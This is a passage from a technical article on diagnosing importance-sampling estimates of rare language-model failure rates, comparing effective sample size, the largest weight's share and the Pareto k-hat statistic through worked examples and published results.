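$$\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{event}}=\frac{N\hat\mu}{\bar w}$$

Here $\bar w$ is estimated from the sample. Importance sampling is more precise than direct sampling when $\bar w$ is below 1, which is the condition from Owen's variance identity.

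In the running example, the baseline is 0.1 hits and the event ESS is 2.65, so the proposal is about 27 times as efficient as direct sampling if the sampled weights are representative. The estimate is still poor, because direct sampling would almost certainly find nothing, and even a large improvement on that may not be good enough to report.

The comparison should also count the samples used to train the proposal. In their toxic-story experiment, Liu and colleagues gave each proposal-based method 14,336 samples, 10,240 for training the proposal and 4,096 for the estimate. A fair baseline is the number of hits that direct sampling would yield from all 14,336. If the evaluator in the running example had spent another 9,000 responses on training, the baseline would rise from 0.1 hits to 1, and the advantage would shrink from a factor of 27 to 2.7.

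### A good estimate with a poor full-sample ESS

A healthy full-sample ESS can accompany a poor event estimate. The reverse also happens, and a proposal close to the ideal one shows why.

Suppose μ is $10^{-4}$, and the proposal draws from the target's failures 99% of the time and from the unmodified target the other 1%. A typical sample of 1,000 responses has 990 hits, each weighing about 0.000101, and 10 ordinary responses, each weighing 100. The ordinary responses have nearly all the weight, so the full-sample ESS is about 10. The hits all have equal event weights, so the event ESS is 990, and the relative standard error is about 0.3%.

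| Sample of 1,000 responses | Hits | Estimate of μ | Full-sample ESS | Event ESS | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, a run with one hit | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Running example | 20 | 0.0001 | 562 | 2.65 | 61% |
| Running example, with every hit at 0.005 | 20 | 0.0001 | 562 | 20 | 22% |
| Nearly ideal proposal | 990 | 0.0001 | 10 | 990 | 0.3% |

Giving the hits equal weights cuts the error from 61% to 22% but leaves the full-sample ESS at 562. Across the table, the full-sample ESS falls as the estimate improves. This does not hold in general, but it shows that the full-sample ESS, whether high or low, is a poor guide to the quality of a rare-event estimate of this kind.

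If the proposal is exactly ideal, the sample contains no ordinary responses instead of 10, and the full-sample ESS rises from 10 to 1,000, even though the self-normalised estimator is then useless.

The full-sample ESS does matter to an evaluator who uses the self-normalised estimator. For a small μ, the variance from step 2 of the derivation reduces to a simple rule:

$$\text{relative standard error (self-normalised)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{event}}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{full}}}}$$

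The first term is the error in the total weight of the hits, and the second is the error in the total weight of all responses. In the running example, the second term is negligible, and the relative standard error is about 62% instead of 61%. With the nearly ideal proposal, the second term dominates, and the relative standard error is 32% instead of 0.3%.

Elvira and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement without rare events when they estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution from a wider normal proposal. With 16 or 256 samples and a proposal standard deviation between 1 and 2.5, the true ESS was above N, because the wider proposal samples the influential outlying values more often than the target does. The weight formula cannot give a value above N, so it showed a loss where there was a gain. They present this as a counterexample to the common belief that a low ESS always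 means importance sampling is failing.

### The sample value cannot fall below 1

The event ESS of a sample with at least one hit lies between 1 and the number of hits, so by the identity above, the plug-in relative standard error is at most 100%. The true relative standard error has no upper bound. For direct sampling with N = 1,000 and μ = $10^{-4}$, the true value is about 320%, but the plug-in value from a run with one hit is 100%.

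Liu and colleagues give the formula for the true value. The squared relative standard error of the standard estimator is $\chi^2/N$, where

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{\left(p_A(x)-q(x)\right)^2}{q(x)}$$

measures the mismatch between the ideal proposal $p_A$ and the actual proposal q. The population counterpart of the event ESS is thus $N/(1+\chi^2)$, which can be anywhere between 0 and N.

They also prove a lower bound on the error that shows how one neglected kind of failure can ruin this number. Suppose some group of failures makes up a fraction ρ of the target's failure probability, and the proposal produces that group with probability η. Their bound implies that the population event ESS is at most $N\eta/\rho^2$, however well the proposal handles all other failures. (They derive it for failures that a wider definition adds after the proposal is built, but the proof works for any group.)

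The earlier variation on the running example had such a group, which supplied 60% of μ but had probability 0.0002 under the proposal. With N = 1,000, the population event ESS is at most 0.56. If the other failures have the weights of the 19 lighter hits in the running example, it is 0.55, and the true relative standard error is about 135%.

Most individual runs, however, have no hit from the neglected group, and their event ESS is about 9.4 if the other hits are typical. The relative standard error is then 32%, so an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate has an upper end of $6.6\times10^{-5}$, well below the true $10^{-4}$. In a run with one hit from the neglected group, the event ESS drops to 1.3. The estimate therefore looks more reliable in runs that underestimate the failure probability than in runs that overestimate it.

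### Proposals for replacing the formula

Martino and Elvira place the formula in a larger family. Let $\bar w_i$ be each weight divided by the total, and choose a number β:

$$\mathrm{ESS}_\beta=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar w_i^{\,\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}$$

The standard formula has β = 2. As β approaches 1, the expression becomes the exponential of the entropy of the weights, known as perplexity. Ecologists use the same family to measure the diversity of species, and a larger β gives less influence to rare species or, here, to light weights. Applied to the event weights of the running example, the family gives:

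| β | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of non-zero weights | 20 |
| 1 | Perplexity | 5.6 |
| 2 | Standard ESS | 2.65 |
| 4 | Best match in one of the simulations below | 1.98 |
| ∞ | Inverse of the largest share | 1.67 |

To choose among them, Martino and Elvira ran simulations of 1,000 samples each, with a standard normal target and various normal proposals, and compared each version with ESS as Kong defined it. The best match was a β of about 4 when the proposal had the wrong mean and about 7.6 when it was too narrow. They therefore suggest a β above 2, which gives a lower estimate of ESS.

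There is little reason to adopt this for rare events. The simulations estimated the mean of a normal distribution with the self-normalised estimator, and the best β differed between the two cases. With event weights, only β = 2 gives the relative standard error exactly. No choice of β removes the lower limit of 1, because every version depends only on the normalised weights in the sample. Martino and Elvira themselves warn that equal weights can occur in catastrophic cases, for example when all samples lie in one flat tail of the target.

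They also require any good ESS formula to double when each sample appears twice. Doubling makes sense if the second set consists of fresh draws that happen to have the same weights, but it is an error if the second set is just a copy of the first.

### Dependent samples

The formulas above assume independent draws. Separate responses from a fixed proposal are independent, but some rare-event methods build responses in stages and resample along the way, copying promising samples, dropping others and evening out the weights. Right after resampling makes all weights equal, the formula for effective sample size gives N. Elvira and colleagues point out that it gives N even if all N samples are copies of a single one.

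Suppose the evaluator in the running example draws 1,000 hits with replacement from the original 20, in proportion to their event weights. The new sample has equal weights and an apparent ESS of 1,000, but about 600 of its hits are copies of the heaviest one. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) describes a correction that counts how often each distinct sample occurs and uses the counts as weights. As the number of draws grows, the corrected ESS approaches the ESS before resampling, which here is 2.65.

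Counting copies does not work if the copies later diverge. Liu and colleagues' proposed method, Weighted Ensemble, generates text from the target model and periodically copies the partial responses that seem most likely to end in failure. Each copy then continues on its own, so the finished responses can all differ even though many share the same opening.

The method was tested on a small story-writing model, with a toxic continuation of probability about $1.24\times10^{-5}$ as the rare event. The version with the largest efficiency gain had an event ESS of 752, which would mean a relative standard error below 4% if the responses were independent. Across 40 runs, however, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 1.55 times their mean. Independent draws with that much spread would have a population event ESS of about 0.4. Shared openings probably don't fully explain this gap, because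 a method that draws independently from a trained proposal showed a similar one in the same test.

Markov chain sampling has a related problem, because it produces each sample by modifying the previous one, which makes neighbouring samples correlated. Wu and Hilton use this kind of sampling to search for prompts that trigger a rare output. The correlation multiplies the squared standard error by $1+2\sum_k\rho_k$, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between event weights k steps apart. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step and decays geometrically, the factor is 19, and the relative standard error of 61% in the running example would become about 270%. Statisticians also use "effective sample size" for the sample size corrected for this correlation, so a report on a chain with importance weights should make clear which one it gives, and usually needs to give both.

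Dependence between samples can also make an estimate more accurate. In another of Elvira and colleagues' examples, the target is a mixture of three normal distributions, and the sampler draws the same number of samples from each component instead of picking a component at random each time. Every weight is 1, so the formula gives N, but the true ESS is about seven times higher.

The weights alone don't show whether dependence is helpful or harmful. Repeating the whole procedure with independent random seeds, as Liu and colleagues did, measures the spread of the estimates directly, whatever the dependence within each run. This multiplies the sampling budget, and a handful of repetitions can still miss failures that the procedure almost never produces.

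## What does the largest weight's share show?

The formula for the largest-weight share, m, is

$$m=\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When the evaluator uses event weights, m is the fraction of the standard estimate that comes from one response, the heaviest hit. In the running example, the heaviest hit weighs 0.060 and all the hits together weigh 0.100, so m is 0.60. Without that hit, the estimate falls from $1.0\times10^{-4}$ to $4.0\times10^{-5}$.

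Over all 1,000 responses, m is only 0.19%, because the largest importance weight is 1.9 and the weights sum to 999.7. That largest weight belongs to ordinary responses, so m computed over hits is the relevant version for the standard estimate of μ, as with effective sample size.

The same calculation works for the k largest weights together. *Discussion of the Paper by Newton and Raftery* plots their combined share against k for a Bayesian model fitted with two different priors. In the running example, the heaviest hit has 60% of the total weight, the heaviest two have 70% and the heaviest five have 82%, so most of the concentration comes from one response.

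### The bounds on effective sample size

The share limits how large or small the effective sample size can be. Let $\bar w_i$ be each weight divided by the total, so that the $\bar w_i$ add up to 1 and the largest is m. The sum of their squares is at least m², because m² is one of the terms. It is at most m, because no $\bar w_i$ exceeds m:

$$m^2\;\le\;\sum_i \bar w_i^2\;\le\;m\sum_i\bar w_i=m$$

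ESS is 1 divided by the sum of squares, so

$$\frac1m\;\le\;\mathrm{ESS}\;\le\;\frac1{m^2}$$

ESS equals 1/m when all the non-zero weights are equal. It approaches 1/m² when one weight is large and many tiny ones make up the rest. The running example has an event ESS of 2.65, between bounds of 1.67 and 2.78, so it is close to the second case.

The event ESS determines the plug-in relative standard error, so the share over hits bounds that as well. For a large N, the error lies between about m and √m:

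| Share over hits | Event ESS | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.7 to 2.8 | 60% to 77% |
| 0.25 | 4 to 16 | 25% to 50% |
| 0.10 | 10 to 100 | 10% to 32% |
| 0.01 | 100 to 10,000 | 1% to 10% |

The reciprocal of the largest share, 1/m, can itself serve as an effective sample size. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, list five conditions for such a measure, including that it equal N only when all weights are equal and 1 only when a single weight holds the entire total. Both 1/m and the standard formula meet all five.

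They also compared 1/m and the standard formula with ESS as Kong defined it. The test was to estimate the mean of a standard normal distribution from a normal proposal with the same variance but a shifted mean. Kong's ESS always lay between 1/m and the standard formula. With 1,000 samples, the standard formula was closer for most shifts, but 1/m became a good approximation as the proposal moved further from the target. They then used each measure to decide when to resample in a particle filter tracking the volatility of a simulated financial series. At equal resampling rates, 1/m gave the smaller tracking error.

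These tests did not involve rare events, and the event ESS has an exact relation to the standard error when estimating μ. The tests therefore give little reason to prefer 1/m for that purpose, but they show that the two measures need different thresholds. For 1,000 weights chosen uniformly at random from all sets that add up to 1, Martino and colleagues found that the standard ESS averaged 50% of N, while 1/m averaged 14%.

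### Checking the heaviest response

The largest weight's share is useful in practice because it identifies a particular response that the evaluator can read. The bounds alone would add little for an evaluator who already had the event ESS.

In the running example, the judge may have misclassified the heaviest hit. If that response is not a failure, the correct estimate from this sample is $4.0\times10^{-5}$. The weight could also be wrong, for instance because the software computed the two sets of token probabilities with different sampling settings. Checking one response for both errors takes little work, and no other hit has nearly as much influence on the estimate.

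If the heaviest hit is a real failure with the right weight, it should stay in the estimate. Always discarding the largest event weight would bias the estimator downward and make the remaining data look better than they are. Without the heaviest hit, the other nineteen have a largest share of 0.25 and an event ESS of 9.4, but the evaluator has removed the evidence that the proposal undersamples some failures. The evaluator can drop the hit as a sensitivity check but should report the estimates with and without it.

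One heavy hit leaves the total failure probability very uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that all failures of its kind have weight 0.060 and that the lighter hits contribute a fixed $4.0\times10^{-5}$. For one observed heavy hit, the usual 95% interval for the expected number of such hits is about 0.025 to 5.6. The total failure probability could therefore be between about $4\times10^{-5}$ and $3.7\times10^{-4}$. The standard error of 61% gives a two-standard-error range from below zero to $2.2\times10^{-4}$, which is too low at both ends.

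In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated how often versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code still wrote insecure code. They used a proposal that reverses the effect of the fine-tuning. For one target, a direct count of five failures gave a probability of about $1.0\times10^{-4}$. Importance sampling with 1,024 responses gave an estimate 11 times as high, because a rare failure appeared once and dominated the estimate.

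Their 95% interval for the ratio of the two estimates ran from 0.19 to 52. They bootstrapped it, recomputing the ratio on samples redrawn with replacement from the originals. A given response is missing from about 37% of these redraws, which probably explains why the lower end is so far below 11.

Rechecking the heaviest hits will not find failures that the judge missed, and a missed failure can change the estimate much more than a misjudged hit. In the running example, 490 of the responses classified as ordinary weigh 1.9 each. If one of them is actually a failure, the estimate rises from $1.0\times10^{-4}$ to $2.0\times10^{-3}$. So it is worth also rechecking some of the heavy responses classified as ordinary.

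### Why the estimated variance can mislead

The more traditional check is the estimated variance. In *Bayesian Inference in Econometric Models Using Monte Carlo Integration*, Geweke (1989) introduced relative numerical efficiency to evaluate a proposal and gave conditions under which importance sampling converges and its numerical accuracy can be assessed reliably. An evaluator cannot determine from these conditions whether a particular sample is large enough.

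Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance cannot show in general whether the sample is large enough. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size, depending only on ε, by which the estimated variance has fallen below ε at least once with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every target and proposal, and for every function whose mean square under the target is at most 1. But an accurate estimate can require an arbitrarily large sample, so stopping once the estimated variance is below ε must sometimes mean stopping far too early.

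The proof uses the average weight being 1, which restricts how often large weights can occur. At some sample size below the theorem's limit, the sample probably contains no weight large enough to push the estimated variance above ε. The limit is impractically high, about $2\times10^{303}$ for ε = 0.1, and Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a realistic one exists. They offer the theorem as a conceptual objection to the variance test.

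The earlier coin example shows the problem at a realistic sample size of 100 sequences. A typical sample gives an estimate of about 0.08 for the average weight, with a standard error of about 0.05. The true average is 1, so the estimate is off by 0.92, or roughly twenty standard errors. The largest weight makes up about 54% of the total, which is a clear warning.

However, the standard error is about 59% of the estimate, so the *relative* standard error also gives a warning. The theorem concerns the variance itself. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that self-normalised versions have the same defect but say they have no proof. The event ESS is one of these versions, because it depends on the variance divided by the squared estimate, so the theorem does not show that the event ESS is useless or that the largest share is better.

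### What a small share guarantees

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose using the *expected* largest share, $q_n$, which is the average of m over repeated samples of size n. The evaluator accepts n as large enough if $q_n$ is below some threshold; they give 0.01 as an example. They prefer $q_n$ to an estimated variance because m is not itself an importance-sampling estimate, whereas the variance estimate is unreliable in just the cases where the main estimate is.

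Their heuristic argument explains why $q_n$ stays well above zero until n is large enough. Suppose the log-weights of the target's responses cluster around their average, and n is well below the sample size that the target requires. Let a be the weight that the proposal exceeds about once in n draws, so the largest weight in the sample is about a. Responses with weights below a make up only a small part of the target's probability, and most of that part comes from weights close to a. The sample contains only a few weights close to a, so the sum of the weights is of the same order as a, and the largest weight is a substantial fraction of the total.

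They prove in full generality that a small $q_n$ is *necessary*. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the average absolute error in estimating the constant 1, then

$$q_n\le C\max\left\{\frac1n,\;\frac{\log\log(1/\varepsilon_n)}{\log(1/\varepsilon_n)}\right\}$$

where C is an unspecified constant. As the error tends to zero, so must the expected share. The bound is far too loose for practical use, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. An average error of one in a million only guarantees that $q_n$ is below 0.19C.

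The same theorem applies to rare events. Beh and colleagues point out that the estimate divided by μ is an average of weights whose target is the original one restricted to failures. So if the average relative error in the estimate of μ is small, the largest weight's expected share among the hits must also be small.

A small largest share does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample with a uniform proposal over a large number of points. The target gives slightly more than half of its probability to one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With a million points and 1,000 draws, the sample misses that one point 99.9% of the time. When it does, all the weights are 0.5 and the largest share is 0.001, a tenth of the suggested threshold, but the estimate of the constant 1 is 0.5.

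They do prove a form of sufficiency for Gibbs distributions, a family from statistical physics in which the probability of a state depends exponentially on its energy. The proposal and the target are the same system at two different temperatures. The theorem makes these assumptions as the system grows:

- The energies grow no faster than in proportion to the system's size.
- The logarithm of the normalising constant, divided by the size, approaches a smooth limit. This rules out an abrupt (first-order) phase transition anywhere between the two temperatures.
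- That limit is not a straight line over any range of temperatures.
- The logarithm of the number of samples, divided by the size, also approaches a limit.

The largest weight's expected share then shrinks exponentially with system size if the number of samples grows faster than a critical rate, but not if it grows more slowly. This rate is also the threshold above which importance sampling estimates the normalising constant accurately.

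This result supports using the largest weight's share, but it is about growth rates as systems get ever larger. It does not justify 0.01 or any other threshold at a fixed sample size, and it gives no error bar. An evaluator with one target, one proposal and 1,000 responses cannot check whether the result's conditions hold.

### One run, repeated runs and subsamples

The number of hits also limits what the share can show. With h hits, m is at least 1/h, because the largest of h weights cannot be below their average. A single hit always gives m = 1, even if the proposal is excellent and the evaluator was unlucky. A share of 0.01 over hits requires at least 100 hits, even if they all have the same weight. A proposal with a 2% hit rate takes about 5,000 responses to produce that many.

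The share from a single run can also be misleading. Suppose the proposal in the running example produces hits like the heaviest one with probability 0.001, and the total weight of the other hits stays at 0.040. The true μ is then $1.0\times10^{-4}$. In 37% of runs, no such hit occurs, the share is 0.25 and the estimate is 2.5 times too low. In another 37%, one occurs, the share is 0.60 and the estimate is correct. In 18%, two occur, the share is 0.375 and the estimate is 1.6 times too high. Here a share of 0.25 usually comes with a worse estimate than a share of 0.60, even though the lower share looks better.

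The average share over many runs is about 0.40, from which the evaluator would conclude that 1,000 responses are too few. Chatterjee and Diaconis averaged 500 simulated samples for each sample size in their coin example. They also averaged 31 repetitions for a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had studied, which involves paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never visit the same point twice. The average share was above 0.2 with 1,000 paths, began to get small around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000.

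Repetition is expensive when every response needs a language model and a judge. A cheaper option is to draw random subsamples from the existing responses and see how the average share changes with their size. The table gives approximate averages for the running example and for the version in which all twenty hits weigh 0.005:

| Responses | Running example | Equal event weights |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
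| 500 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 (full sample) | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With equal weights, the share falls by at least half each time the sample doubles. In the running example it does not fall, so the added responses have not yet made the estimate depend less on its heaviest hit. This pattern is more informative than the single value of 0.60, but all the subsamples come from the same twenty hits, so none can contain a hit heavier than the heaviest of those twenty.

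Fresh runs can reveal a kind of failure that the first run missed. In the earlier variation, where the proposal produces one important kind of failure with probability 0.0002, a single run of 1,000 responses has an 18% chance of including it, and ten runs have an 86% chance. The chance rises because of the 9,000 extra responses, so the evaluator should pool all ten runs for the final estimate and compute the largest weight's share over the pooled hits.

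## What does the Pareto tail estimate add?

Effective sample size and the largest weight's share describe only the weights already in the sample. The Pareto tail estimate, k-hat, comes from a curve fitted to the largest weights. That curve also gives a rough idea of how much larger the next few weights could be, and so whether a bigger sample would stabilize the importance-sampling estimate or shift it substantially.

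### The generalized Pareto distribution

The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, which describes values above a threshold u. If a weight W exceeds u, the probability that it also exceeds some higher value y is

$$P(W>y\mid W>u)=\left(1+k\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here σ sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is negative, the weights have a maximum. If k is 0, the probability decays exponentially. If k is positive, the probability eventually falls as a power of y, so doubling y divides it by $2^{1/k}$. That is a factor of 4 at k = 0.5, about 2.7 at k = 0.7 and only 2 at k = 1.

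A slowly falling tail can make averages infinite. The average of $W^m$ is finite only if m is below 1/k, so the variance of W is infinite when k is at least 0.5, and its mean is infinite when k is at least 1. The usual standard error assumes a finite variance.

A theorem that Pickands proved in 1975 implies that, above a high enough threshold, the tails of most textbook continuous distributions are close to a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This is why one family of curves can be used for many kinds of weights. Usually, nobody can check whether a given set of importance weights meets the theorem's conditions, and Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, make the working assumption that it does.

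### Pareto smoothing, step by step

Their method, PSIS, uses the fitted curve both to diagnose the weights and to replace the largest ones. For S weights it works like this:

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. For 1,000 weights, M is 94. The threshold u is the largest weight left over.
2. Fit k and σ to these M weights by a method that Zhang and Stephens published in 2009. It tries a few dozen values of the ratio k/σ, finds the best k for each, and averages the ratios in proportion to how well they fit. The k that goes with the average ratio is the estimate.
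3. Pull this estimate towards 0.5, as though ten extra tail points had suggested that value: $\hat k=(Mk_{\text{fit}}+5)/(M+10)$.
4. Replace the M weights, in order, by evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, at probabilities $(z-\tfrac12)/M$ for z = 1 to M. These are close to the values that M draws from the curve would have on average (the expected order statistics).
5. Lower any replacement that exceeds the largest raw weight to that weight.
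6. Warn the user if k-hat is above a limit that depends on S.

An evaluator can compute k-hat and leave the weights alone, so the diagnostic does not commit anyone to the smoothing.

Smoothing accepts some bias to reduce variance. Vehtari and colleagues illustrate this with an exponential target of mean 1 and an exponential proposal of mean 1/3, whose weights follow an exact Pareto distribution with k about 0.67. They estimated the average weight from raw weights, from weights truncated at √S times their average, and from smoothed weights. Raw weights gave the least bias but by far the most scatter. Smoothed weights gave much less scatter than raw weights and less bias than truncated weights. Across six such proposals, with k from 0.23 to 0.9 and sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, smoothing always had a lower root mean squared error than raw weights. Truncation was slightly better than smoothing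 in one case, at k = 0.5 with intermediate sample sizes.

The largest smoothed weight is of order $S^k$, so smoothing acts much like truncating the distribution at that value. For exact Pareto weights, this biases the estimate down by a fraction $S^{k-1}$ of the mean. With 1,000 weights, the estimate is about 13% too low at k = 0.7 and 25% too low at k = 0.8, which understates how often the model fails. Below about 0.7, variance contributes more to the error than bias does, so a standard error computed from the smoothed weights is still useful. Above 0.7, bias dominates and the standard error is too small.

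### Where the limits come from

The largest of S draws from a tail with shape k is of order $S^k$. It adds about $S^k/S=S^{k-1}$ to the average, and when k is well above 0.5 this sets the scale of the error. (When k is well below 0.5, the familiar $S^{-1/2}$ applies.) Asking for $S^{k-1}$ to be at most 10% gives the required sample size:

$$S\ge 10^{1/(1-k)}$$

| k | Required sample size | Increase in S needed to halve the error |
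|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 320 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 1,000 times |

Solving for k instead gives the largest acceptable k-hat for a given sample, $1-1/\log_{10}S$. This is 0.5 for 100 weights, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. Because the standard error becomes untrustworthy above 0.7 however large the sample, the limit stops there:

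$$\hat k<\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right)$$

The cap of 0.7 applies above about 2,200 weights. The R package loo uses the capped limit, according to its documentation page *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*. The R package posterior computes the limit without the cap and reports the bias that arises when k-hat exceeds 0.7 in a separate, optional message (source file *Pareto khat diagnostic*). With 100,000 weights, a k-hat of 0.75 therefore fails in loo but passes in posterior.

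An earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) recommended a warning when k-hat was above 0.7, whatever the sample size. The R Project's *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* describes the change from fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 to the present rule, which is stricter for small samples. For example, a k-hat of 0.6 from 100 weights was acceptable under the 0.7 cut-off but is not now.

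Vehtari and colleagues call the number 10 in the formula an ad hoc choice, based on a 10% rule and on their experiments. They also give a rough effective sample size for a known k, $S/10^{k/(1-k)}$. At the required sample size this equals 10 for every k, which would mean a relative standard error of about 30%. So the required sample size is roughly where an estimate becomes usable, and a user who wants precision needs more samples than the formula requires.

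They find some support in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result that the required sample size is about $\exp(D)$. If the weights are exactly Pareto, the logarithm of that size also grows like 1/(1−k) as k approaches 1. However, only the growth rates agree. For the exponential example with k = 0.9, $\exp(D)$ is about 800, compared with ten billion in the table.

### How well the limits did in tests

The most direct test again used exponential distributions, with k from 0.1 to 0.95. Vehtari and colleagues ran each simulation 10,000 times to find the sample size that reduced the root mean squared error of the average weight to 0.05. The required sample size closely followed the predicted curve and became impractically large soon after k passed 0.7.

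These weights suit the method perfectly, so the paper also tests pairs of normal and Student-t distributions in which the proposal was slightly off-centre and usually too narrow. The simulations used 1 to 64 dimensions and up to 100,000 samples, with 1,000 repetitions each. The error again fell at close to the rate predicted from k-hat, and smoothed weights had the smallest error in nearly every case.

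Cross-validation provided a test on real data. It predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others, and importance sampling can approximate this without refitting the model every time. Vehtari and colleagues fitted models of 105 proteins to data from 283 tumours, with 4,000 samples per model, and then did the exact refits to measure the approximation's errors. The reported standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 and failed above it. K-hat was above 0.7 for 352 predictions when the models used normal errors, and for 53 when they used Student-t errors, which reduce the influence of outliers.

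A guide from Stan, the statistical software project behind both R packages, has an example with known answers. It uses five sets of 4,000 draws from Student-t distributions with true k values of 0.33, 0.40, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. The k-hat estimates were 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.69 and 1.0. K-hat is good at catching mistakes like the one in the last set, where the usual formula gave the sample mean a standard error of 1.5 even though the distribution has no mean.

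These tests estimated average weights, means, squares and predictive densities. None of them estimated the probability of a rare event.

### Aren't the weights of a text bounded?

A language model has a finite vocabulary, and evaluators limit the length of its responses, so the number of possible responses is finite. The importance weights therefore have a maximum, and all their moments, including the variance, are finite. On this view, k-hat estimates the heaviness of a tail already known to be harmless.

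The objection is correct in the limit of infinitely many samples, but the bound can be extremely large. If no token's ratio exceeds 1.2, the weight of a 500-token response is only guaranteed to stay below $1.2^{500}$, or about $4\times10^{39}$. Vehtari and colleagues reply that when the bound is far above every weight in the sample, the average behaves as if there were no bound, and k-hat describes that behaviour. For instance, the true k must be below 1 because the expected weight is always 1, but k-hat can still exceed 1, which means that the sample looks like one from a distribution with no finite mean.

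The log-normal approximation from the section on long texts lets us check this reply. Log-normal weights have no upper bound, but all their moments are finite and their limiting k is 0, so a diagnostic of the true tail should always pass them. The table shows approximate values of k-hat from 1,000 responses alongside the true relative standard error of the average weight, for models whose token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1.

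| Tokens | Approximate k-hat | True relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 470% |

The limit for 1,000 weights is 0.67, so the good estimate passes the k-hat check and the two poor ones fail. K-hat also improves appropriately with sample size. With a million responses of 500 tokens, it falls to about 0.6, and the true error is about 1%. This makes k-hat more useful here than an estimate of the limiting tail would be.

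Published results in high dimensions support this. Vehtari and colleagues used a normal target in 1 to 1,024 dimensions and a Student-t proposal, whose heavier tails guarantee bounded weights. They drew 10,000 samples each time. As the dimension rose, k-hat went from negative to above 0.7 and eventually above 1. By 128 dimensions, only a few weights were noticeably above zero. By 512, halving the error would have taken about 16 times as many samples. The bound at 1,024 dimensions was about $2\times10^{77}$, far larger than any weight in the sample.

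High dimension doesn't always produce a high k-hat, though. In a density-estimation problem with 400 unknowns, many of them strongly dependent, the average k-hat over repeated runs was 0.43 with 100 samples and 0.55 with 10,000. The smoothed estimates were already good with 100 samples.

The reply probably holds when the tail continues smoothly past the largest weight in the sample, as it does in all of these examples. It fails when there is a gap, as in the earlier variation on the running example, where most samples contain none of the heaviest failures. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can be constructed, citing Chatterjee and Diaconis's single-point counterexample, but say they have not seen them in practice except with very small samples. They worked mostly on Bayesian statistics, though, and such gaps may be more common in a language model with several distinct kinds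 of failure.

### All the weights, or only those of the hits?

A k-hat computed from all the importance weights indicates how reliable their average is, and that average is the denominator of the self-normalised estimator. The error of the standard estimate depends instead on the tail of the weights for samples where the event occurs.

In the running example, the two tails share no responses. The heaviest hit has a weight of 0.060, while each of the 980 ordinary responses has a weight of at least 0.14, so none of the 94 largest weights belongs to a hit. A weight of 0.060 is small compared with the average weight of 1, but it is 600 times the estimate of μ. If the heaviest ordinary weights were spread evenly between 1.7 and 2.1 instead of all being 1.9, k-hat on all the weights would be well below zero. That is an excellent score, even though the estimate of μ would still depend mostly on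 one response.

Software can lead an evaluator into this mistake. The loo package has a function for weighted averages that also returns a k-hat specific to the quantity being averaged. But according to the package's manual, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models*, by Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues, the function uses the k-hat of all the weights when the quantity takes only two values, as an indicator of failure does. The manual also warns that a small k-hat is necessary for a reliable result but not sufficient.

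The fallback makes sense for common events. The event weights are the original weights multiplied by 0 or 1, which cannot make the tail heavier, so if the original weights have finite variance, the event weights do too. This guarantee is of little use for a rare event, because the variance can be finite and still enormous relative to μ². For rare events, the evaluator therefore has to pass the event weights to the fitting function directly.

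Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing a k-hat specific to the quantity of interest, but they advise against smoothing the products of weight and quantity, because smoothing the numerator and denominator separately adds bias. That objection does not apply to the standard estimator, which has no denominator, but cutting off the tail still biases the estimate downward.

### Zeros among the event weights

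Passing all 1,000 event weights to the software doesn't work either, because 980 of them are zero. The tail would be the 94 or 95 largest event weights, which consist of the weights of the 20 hits and about 75 zeros, and no smooth curve fits that mixture. The fitting code in loo, *Estimate parameters of the Generalized Pareto distribution*, subtracts the threshold from the tail values and then divides by their lower quartile. If that quartile is zero, the calculation fails and the function returns a k-hat of infinity, whatever the weights of the hits.

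The zeros don't distort the fit once there are more hits than tail points, because the tail then contains only hits. At a hit rate of 2%, this takes more than 22,500 responses, or about 450 hits. An evaluator with fewer responses should fit the tail to the hits alone. Dropping the zeros doesn't change the shape of the tail, because the fitted curve describes only values above the threshold.

The relevant limit for the Pareto tail estimate depends on the number of hits rather than the total number of responses. The estimate of μ is the fraction of responses that are hits multiplied by the average weight of a hit. A heavy tail affects the average weight, and the error in that average depends on how many hits there are. With 20 hits in 1,000 responses, the relevant limit is 0.23, but software that receives all the event weights will use 1,000 as the sample size and set the limit at 0.67.

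### How many hits does a fit need?

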